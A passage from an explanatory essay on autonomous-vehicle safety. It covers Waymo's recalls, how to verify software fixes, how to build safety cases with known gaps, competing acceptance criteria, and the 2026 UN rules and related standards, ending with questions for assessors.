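The description in the second step determines how much the repair covers. After the Phoenix events, Waymo improved how its cars handled freeway closures, but a month later other Waymo cars drove between cones in the Bay Area. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone, but a car could also meet emergency vehicles in its path with no construction zone in sight, as one did in November.

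Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that that car had met what Californians call a traffic break. A patrol car zigzags across all the lanes with its lights on so that nobody can pass, which gives crews time to clear something from the road ahead. Hogan had never heard of traffic breaks when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The class "construction zone" is too narrow to include this situation, while "somebody with authority has closed the road ahead" includes cones, signs, officers and zigzagging patrol cars. Engineers using the broader class would know to test for each of these, though they would still have to write separate tests.

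A class can also be too broad to be useful. "The car misjudged a situation" covers every incident in the table and doesn't help testers decide what to test. A good description identifies a cause that engineers can look for in the software and a condition that testers can create.

### Checking that a fix worked

Testers should first confirm that the old software fails the new tests. If it passes, the tests don't reproduce the fault, so passing them isn't evidence that the repair works. Testers should then run the repaired version through the whole class, including some variations hidden from the engineers who wrote the fix.

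A repair has to address the cause of the failure. Wired reported in March 2026 that the Austin school district had tried to help train the cars. More examples of the district's buses could help a car recognise flashing lights and stop arms, and so rely less on an assistant's answer, but they would do little for a car that recognises the bus and puts another rule first. If violations continue after such training, the company should ask whether it has treated the wrong cause.

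The next step is a check on the road. Suppose a car used to pass one in 100 stopped school buses, and the company wants to show that the new rate is below one in 1,000. By the 3/p formula, it needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation for 95% confidence. A fleet that meets 500 stopped buses a day would reach that number in six school days. If the company notices only half of all violations, it needs about 6,000 encounters with no violation noticed. These numbers are invented, but a company that counts its encounters can make the same calculation. It should choose the target before it sees the results.

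Releasing a fix in stages makes the comparison fairer. Between 5 and 17 November 2025, some of Waymo's cars had the new software and others did not. Comparing violations per stopped bus in the two groups, in the same city and on the same days, would separate the effect of the fix from changes in season, routes and police attention, which a before-and-after count can't do.

Waymo's board considered how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, and the company later claimed that its cars do better. But on 12 January five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, so the average driver there may be a low standard. The company should aim for much closer to zero violations, because the rule protects children and the car can follow it every time it recognises the signals.

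A repair can also cause the opposite fault, needless stopping. A car that never moves near a bus might sit behind one that has broken down with its lights flashing and delay a fire engine. The company should therefore count needless stops as well as violations, and keep counting after later updates, because an update made two harmless rules dangerous in combination. If a violation of the same class recurs, the engineers should reopen the original analysis, and the company should restrict the cars until it knows why.

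## Deciding whether the system is safe enough

A company has to decide whether its driverless car is safe enough to carry people, both before the first release and after failures like those in the closed freeway lanes. In many countries, a regulator then has to agree. Neither can wait for complete requirements, so both have to judge a safety argument with known gaps.

### A safety case that admits gaps

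Engineers usually build a safety case from claims, arguments and evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something. Evidence, such as test results, establishes facts that people can trust, and an argument connects the evidence to the claim. In a traditional safety case, according to the paper, engineers assume they have analysed all the hazards and conclude that the system is safe if each one is under control.

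Nobody can show that the list of hazards for a driverless taxi is complete, so its developers need claims that don't depend on this. Imagine a company whose top-level claim is that its taxis will cause fewer than 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on the streets of one city. It could support this with four sub-claims:

1. The taxis handle the hazards that the developers know about.
2. Situations that the developers don't know about are rare.
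3. A taxi that meets such a situation nearly always avoids serious harm.
4. The company will notice new hazards in service and act before they injure many people.

The claim about avoiding harm in unknown situations is the hardest to support. Suppose known hazards account for 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which leaves 0.3 for everything else, and a taxi meets a surprise every 100,000 miles. Then on average only 0.3 deaths may result from the 1,000 surprises in 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is this low, the company would have to observe 10,000 surprises without a death, by the 3/p formula, which would take a billion miles. At release it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as how test cars coped with staged surprises, and it should state this openly in the safety case.

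Claims further down are specific enough to test. The fragment below concerns the hand-held stop signs from Koopman's example, with invented numbers.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A taxi moves off against a hand-held stop sign in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters |
| Argument | A large sample of encounters without a violation puts an upper limit on the violation rate |
| Evidence | 3,000 encounters at 60 sets of roadworks, with a safety driver on board and no violations |
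| Assumptions | Future roadworks resemble these 60, reviewers recognised every violation, and the released software is the version tested |
| Known doubts | Encounters at the same roadworks are alike, few took place at night, and no worker gave a hand signal that contradicted the sign |
| Indicators against the claim | Three or more violations in the first 1,000 encounters in service, or remote assistants correcting the car's reading of a sign in over 1% of requests |

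The most serious doubt is whether the encounters are too similar to count as separate samples. If all 3,000 are independent, they are just enough to support the claim. If the encounters at each set of roadworks count as one sample, the company has only 60 samples and can claim only that the rate is below one in 20. The case should give both limits and explain which is nearer the truth. An assessor could then accept the claim for a small fleet while the company collects data from more sites, or keep the taxis away from roadworks until it has done so.

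The company should choose the indicators before release, because it is easy to explain away three violations once they have happened.

### Four criteria for acceptance

Even a well-supported estimate of risk doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that carmakers usually apply this definition to one hazard at a time and consider the car safe once no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

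ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require adding up the risks of individual hazards. If a car had 1,000 hazards that each killed one person every 10 billion miles, each might seem negligible, but together they would cause 10 deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the American rate. UL 4600, a safety standard written for autonomous vehicles, covers the risk of the whole vehicle and highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

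A positive risk balance means that an automated car causes less harm than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed this criterion in 2017 along with other conditions, such as a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics. But the industry usually cites only the risk balance. The criterion is easy to explain, but its result depends on which human drivers, roads and injuries the company uses for comparison.

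The UN rules adopted in 2026 use a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. This is stricter than using the average human driver, but there is no agreed way to measure it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, complained to NHTSA that the draft rules defined neither the baseline nor how to demonstrate equivalence. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, draft guidance leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the benchmark, and does not favor any single approach. A company could therefore choose a model of careful driving that its own car can easily match.

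Koopman and Widen propose a wider definition, under which a system is acceptable if its safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint can limit the total risk, limit the risk to a particular group, or forbid a particular behaviour. They count damage to property and harm to society as losses, regardless of who is to blame. They also drop the usual restriction of a safety case to a given environment, because a driverless car has to stay safe when it unexpectedly ends up outside its ODD.

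### Where the verdicts differ

The four criteria can lead to different verdicts on the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen discuss versions of the first three cars below. The verdicts are judgements about how an assessor would probably apply each criterion.

| Vehicle | No unreasonable risk | Competent and careful driver | Positive risk balance | Koopman and Widen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely crashes but often blocks fire engines | May pass if the assessor counts only crashes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
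| Rolls through empty stop signs and so has fewer rear-end crashes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Halves total deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths | Open to dispute | Fails for pedestrians | Passes | Fails if a constraint protects pedestrians |
| Crashes less than the average driver but more than a careful one | Open to dispute | Fails | Passes | Depends on the constraints |

San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work. This interference is a problem, but it would hardly affect a risk balance based on injuries, because nobody definitively showed that any of the cases had harmed a person.

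A similar disagreement arose over Waymo's cars, which had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo still recalled them for passing school buses, and California barred them from freeways. NHTSA looks for a pattern of incidents that it can link to a defect, and according to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically considered whether a vehicle reduces harm overall. Waymo's cars can therefore be safer than human drivers and still have a safety defect.

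The hardest case is when self-driving cars reduce total deaths but kill more pedestrians. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people, 20 of them pedestrians, and self-driving cars would kill 50, 40 of them pedestrians. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10, but twice as many pedestrians would die, and most pedestrians gain nothing from the cars. Banning the cars would result in 50 more deaths than allowing them. A regulator may have a better option, such as allowing them only on motorways until they can detect pedestrians reliably.

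Somebody also has to decide whose constraints count. Koopman and Widen accept that constraints might reduce a system's net benefits, possibly even its net safety. A list of constraints can also be incomplete, like any other list of requirements. For example, it would probably not have mentioned traffic breaks before a Waymo car tried to pass one. Assessors therefore need both a limit on total harm, which covers dangers that nobody named, and constraints, which protect people whose losses are hidden in the total.

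### Positive trust balance

Most of the evidence on rare harms arrives only after release, whichever criterion an assessor chooses. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes a way to make a responsible release decision before that evidence is available.

A developer might simulate 10 billion miles, base the simulations on 100 million miles of recorded driving, and check them with 10 million miles of road tests. A type of event that happens once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of not appearing in the recordings and a 90% chance of not appearing in the road tests. If there were ten such types, three or four would probably be missing from the recordings. Together, the missing types would occur about once in 27 million miles of service.

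Under a positive trust balance, the company must have good reason to expect that the car will meet its safety target, but it needn't be as certain as traditional safety engineering demands. In return, it has to do four things:

- test and analyse the car as far as is reasonably practicable
- follow established engineering practice, for example by never training a network on the data meant for validating it
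- monitor the cars in service and respond to every incident, including near misses
- maintain a strong and open safety culture.

Suppose the evidence suggests a 90% chance that the car will cause 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance that it will cause 5. The expected rate is 0.68, which is lower than the human rate of 1.09. But there is a 10% chance that the car is more than four times as deadly as human drivers.

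The company can limit the harm by starting with a small fleet. If the bad estimate is correct, 8,000 taxis each driving 200 km a day would kill about 18 people a year, while 100 taxis would kill about one person in four years. The company would also discover the problem quickly. If near misses are 1,000 times as common as deaths, the small fleet would have about 19 in its first month, compared with fewer than one if the car is as good as expected. That ratio is invented, and some dangers may cause a death without any near misses first.

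This is a reasonable approach, and it answers part of Strigini's point that a regulator has to decide before the evidence exists, because the regulator could approve 100 cars instead of 8,000. The approach has two weaknesses: other road users bear the uncertainty without having agreed to it, and outsiders find a company's culture hard to measure. Koopman and Wagner themselves warn against setting a low standard at release because later updates are expected to fix the bugs. Regulators can rely less on trust if they fix in advance the size of each stage and the results that would allow the fleet to grow or require it to shrink.

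### Three layers of measures

Monitoring and culture involve the company's managers as well as its engineers. Burton and McDermid sort safety measures into three layers. Technical measures concern the design and analysis of the vehicle. Managerial measures coordinate the people and companies that build, operate and maintain it. Regulatory measures include laws, standards and the incentives they create.

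The San Francisco power cut exposed a problem that each layer could help solve. Engineers could improve the software so that the cars can cross junctions with dead signals without help, managers could keep more remote assistants on call, and the city could require a tested plan for surges in requests for help before it allows a larger fleet. Adding staff might be the quickest remedy, even though the problem began with the software's limitations.

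People in one layer may also wrongly assume that another layer is handling the problem. In Tempe, Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle what the software couldn't, but Uber's managers supervised operators poorly. The NTSB also named Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as a factor in the crash. A safety case should therefore include claims about staffing and maintenance, and name the person responsible for each claim.

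### What the UN rules require

Most regulation has been national or regional, but the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted global rules for automated driving systems on 24 June 2026. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) compares the two versions of these rules. The UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as Japan and the members of the EU, and they recognise each other's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether and how to adopt it. Both cover any system that performs the whole driving task within its ODD, even if a person must be ready to take over.

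The table summarises the main requirements, as Inside Global Tech and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describe them, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's objections to the January draft of the GTR.

| Subject | Requirement | Carmakers' objection |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Explain how the chosen scenarios cover the reasonably foreseeable situations | No guidance on how many scenarios are enough |
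| Safety case | Present claims, arguments and evidence for an authority or assessor to review | Needs more documents than a safety demonstration does, and no country has the capacity for such deep reviews |
| Safety management | Run a safety management system, which auditors examine | No stated audit frequency, and unclear qualifications for auditors |
| Testing | Combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible | Too much detail, down to the qualifications of individual staff |
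| Service | Monitor the cars and report significant safety events | Could include trivial injuries and duplicate existing American reports |

Under the rules on scenarios, the manufacturer must describe how it selects scenarios to cover the "reasonably foreseeable situations and conditions" the car will encounter, as GlobalAutoRegs words it, but doesn't have to prove that its list is complete. The Alliance objects that this creates an infinite test space. The wording does give no stopping point, but a fixed number of scenarios would be worse, because developers could fit their cars to them. An authority could instead ask the manufacturer to estimate how much it has not yet seen.

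Deciding what is foreseeable also takes judgement. An annex to the draft lists animal behaviours in as much detail as pedestrian and cyclist behaviours. According to the session notes on GlobalAutoRegs, when one group proposed counting animals as road users, some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

A June amendment made the testing rules more explicit about uncertainty shortly before their adoption. It requires manufacturers to document the scope of each set of simulation tools and identify its limitations (GlobalAutoRegs has the proposal). An assessor can then check whether the safety case relies on a simulator for something it can't represent, such as long runs of missed detections.

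Some driving rules in the January draft are absolute. The car's driving must not cause collisions, and the car must obey traffic rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation would prefer a limit on unreasonable risk, because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably.

The Alliance also questions a rule that a car must stay where it is after a collision until a road safety agent directs it to move, because help may be far away. But a 2023 collision in San Francisco shows a good reason for such a rule. A robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over, dragging her underneath.

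### When the rules take effect

In June 2026, CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, estimated that the UN's global safety framework for automated driving would be implemented around late 2026 or early 2027 (*Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework*, 2026).

The June vote approved the text of the binding version, which is due to become UN Regulation No. 185, but did not bring it into force. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), issued on 30 July, gave governments six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members do so, the Regulation will be adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027.

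The GTR has formally existed since June but has no legal force of its own. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that member countries are supposed to begin incorporating it into their national rules, and must explain in writing why if they can't. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal safety rule specific to automated driving is in force.

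In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules as the start of an evolving framework and cautioned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology. This description is fair because an approval under the rules depends heavily on how well the authority examines the manufacturer's case.

### Three standards and one company's criteria

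Companies can use voluntary standards to prepare a safety case. The third edition of UL 4600 came out in 2023, ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 and ISO/TS 5083 in 2025. None of them sets a maximum death rate, and they differ in how they treat unknowns.

UL 4600 has long lists of things to consider when writing a safety case, including unusual conditions in the ODD. It also allows for substantial uncertainty at release, but the company must track safety performance indicators and use what it learns in service to find hazards missing from the case. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448, by contrast, is based on the assumption that developers can bring the risk down to a reasonable level before the first release. The drawback of UL 4600's flexibility is that whoever writes the case decides what "safe" means in it.

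ISO/TS 5083 gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating a whole automated driving system. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so developers still try to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios and monitor the vehicles after deployment. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI components inside a vehicle. For these components, an unknown may be an input that was not represented in the training data and causes a network to give a wrong answer. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses such inputs by setting requirements on data, testing, protective design and monitoring in operation. A company with a learned pedestrian detector could use ISO/PAS 8800 for the detector, ISO/TS 5083 for the car's development and UL 4600 for the overall safety case.

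Waymo's approach to release decisions, published in 2023, aims for the absence of unreasonable risk and covers hazards from the vehicle's design, driving behaviour and operation in service. Waymo treats the safety estimate before release as a prediction to check against later experience, which is close to UL 4600 and to a positive trust balance. The approach is broader than Waymo's public messages, where Koopman and Widen found that the primary criterion was a positive risk balance. But the published approach does not include the pass marks for each release, so outsiders can't check whether a given version met them.

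### Can anyone check a case that the maker wrote?

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that supports that conclusion. Britain's air force had a safety case for its Nimrod patrol aircraft, but one caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, and that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so many years. A team whose driverless cars have a good crash record could easily make the same assumption.

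A list of known doubts helps, but the people who argue that the car is safe also write the list. A stronger precaution is to pay a separate team to argue that the car is unsafe, and to publish how many of its objections led to changes. The January draft of the UN rules requires an independent review. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation notes that the draft doesn't specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and wants to allow internal reviewers who are organisationally separate. Internal reviewers would know the system better and could start sooner, but their careers would still depend on the company. An authority could accept them for routine updates and require outside reviewers for a first release or a larger ODD.

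The manufacturer also picks the scenarios, runs the simulator and selects the human benchmark. Under the draft, authorities may run confirmatory tests but don't have to. The Alliance suggests that auditing the manufacturer's tests could be an effective and less burdensome alternative. An audit can show that the manufacturer ran its tests properly, but reveals little about scenarios the manufacturer never thought of. Tests that the authority chooses and keeps secret can reveal more about those scenarios, but they can't establish a very low failure rate. Passing 300 of them without a failure shows only that the car fails in fewer than about 1% of such tests.

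Assessors may also lack the skills or access to judge what they receive. The Alliance told NHTSA that no jurisdiction could yet review safety cases as deeply as the draft expected. Its members would benefit from lighter reviews, but the claim is plausible because few people outside the companies have built such systems. Authorities could hire specialists and share reviews between countries.

Confidentiality is harder to resolve. Carmakers fear that trade secrets will leak and that American courts will make them hand over internal analyses in lawsuits. If a company lists its doubts frankly, plaintiffs could use the list against it, so its lawyers may advise the engineers to write less. The Alliance wants legal protection for such analyses, but complete protection would leave injured people unable to show what the company knew. A narrower rule could protect only doubts that the company disclosed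 to the regulator before release and then acted on.

The Alliance also argues, correctly, that rules about management and documents don't guarantee any minimum level of safety. A few fixed tests, such as braking for a child dummy, would guarantee a minimum in the situations they cover, but the safety case is still needed for all the others.

### Questions for an assessor

An assessor with limited time will learn more from pointed questions than from reading a long case from beginning to end. These ask for things that a company can't easily produce after the fact:

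1. Which test result would have made you postpone the release, and when did you write that down?
2. How often do you expect the car to meet a situation you haven't seen, and how did you calculate this?
3. Which sub-claim has the weakest evidence, and does the top-level claim survive if it is false?
4. Which version of the software produced each piece of evidence, and why does the evidence apply to this one?
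5. Which human drivers do you compare the car with, and does it still do better than sober, attentive ones on the same roads?
6. Who will face more risk than today? In San Francisco, 11 of the fire department's 74 reports came from the area around one small, poor district, the Tenderloin.
7. What does the car do if it finds itself outside its ODD without warning, and where have you tested this?
8. May we pick recordings at random from your full archive and run scenarios that you haven't seen?
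9. Who tried to prove that the car is unsafe, and what did you change as a result?
10. Who can take the fleet off the road tonight, and which indicator would make them do it?
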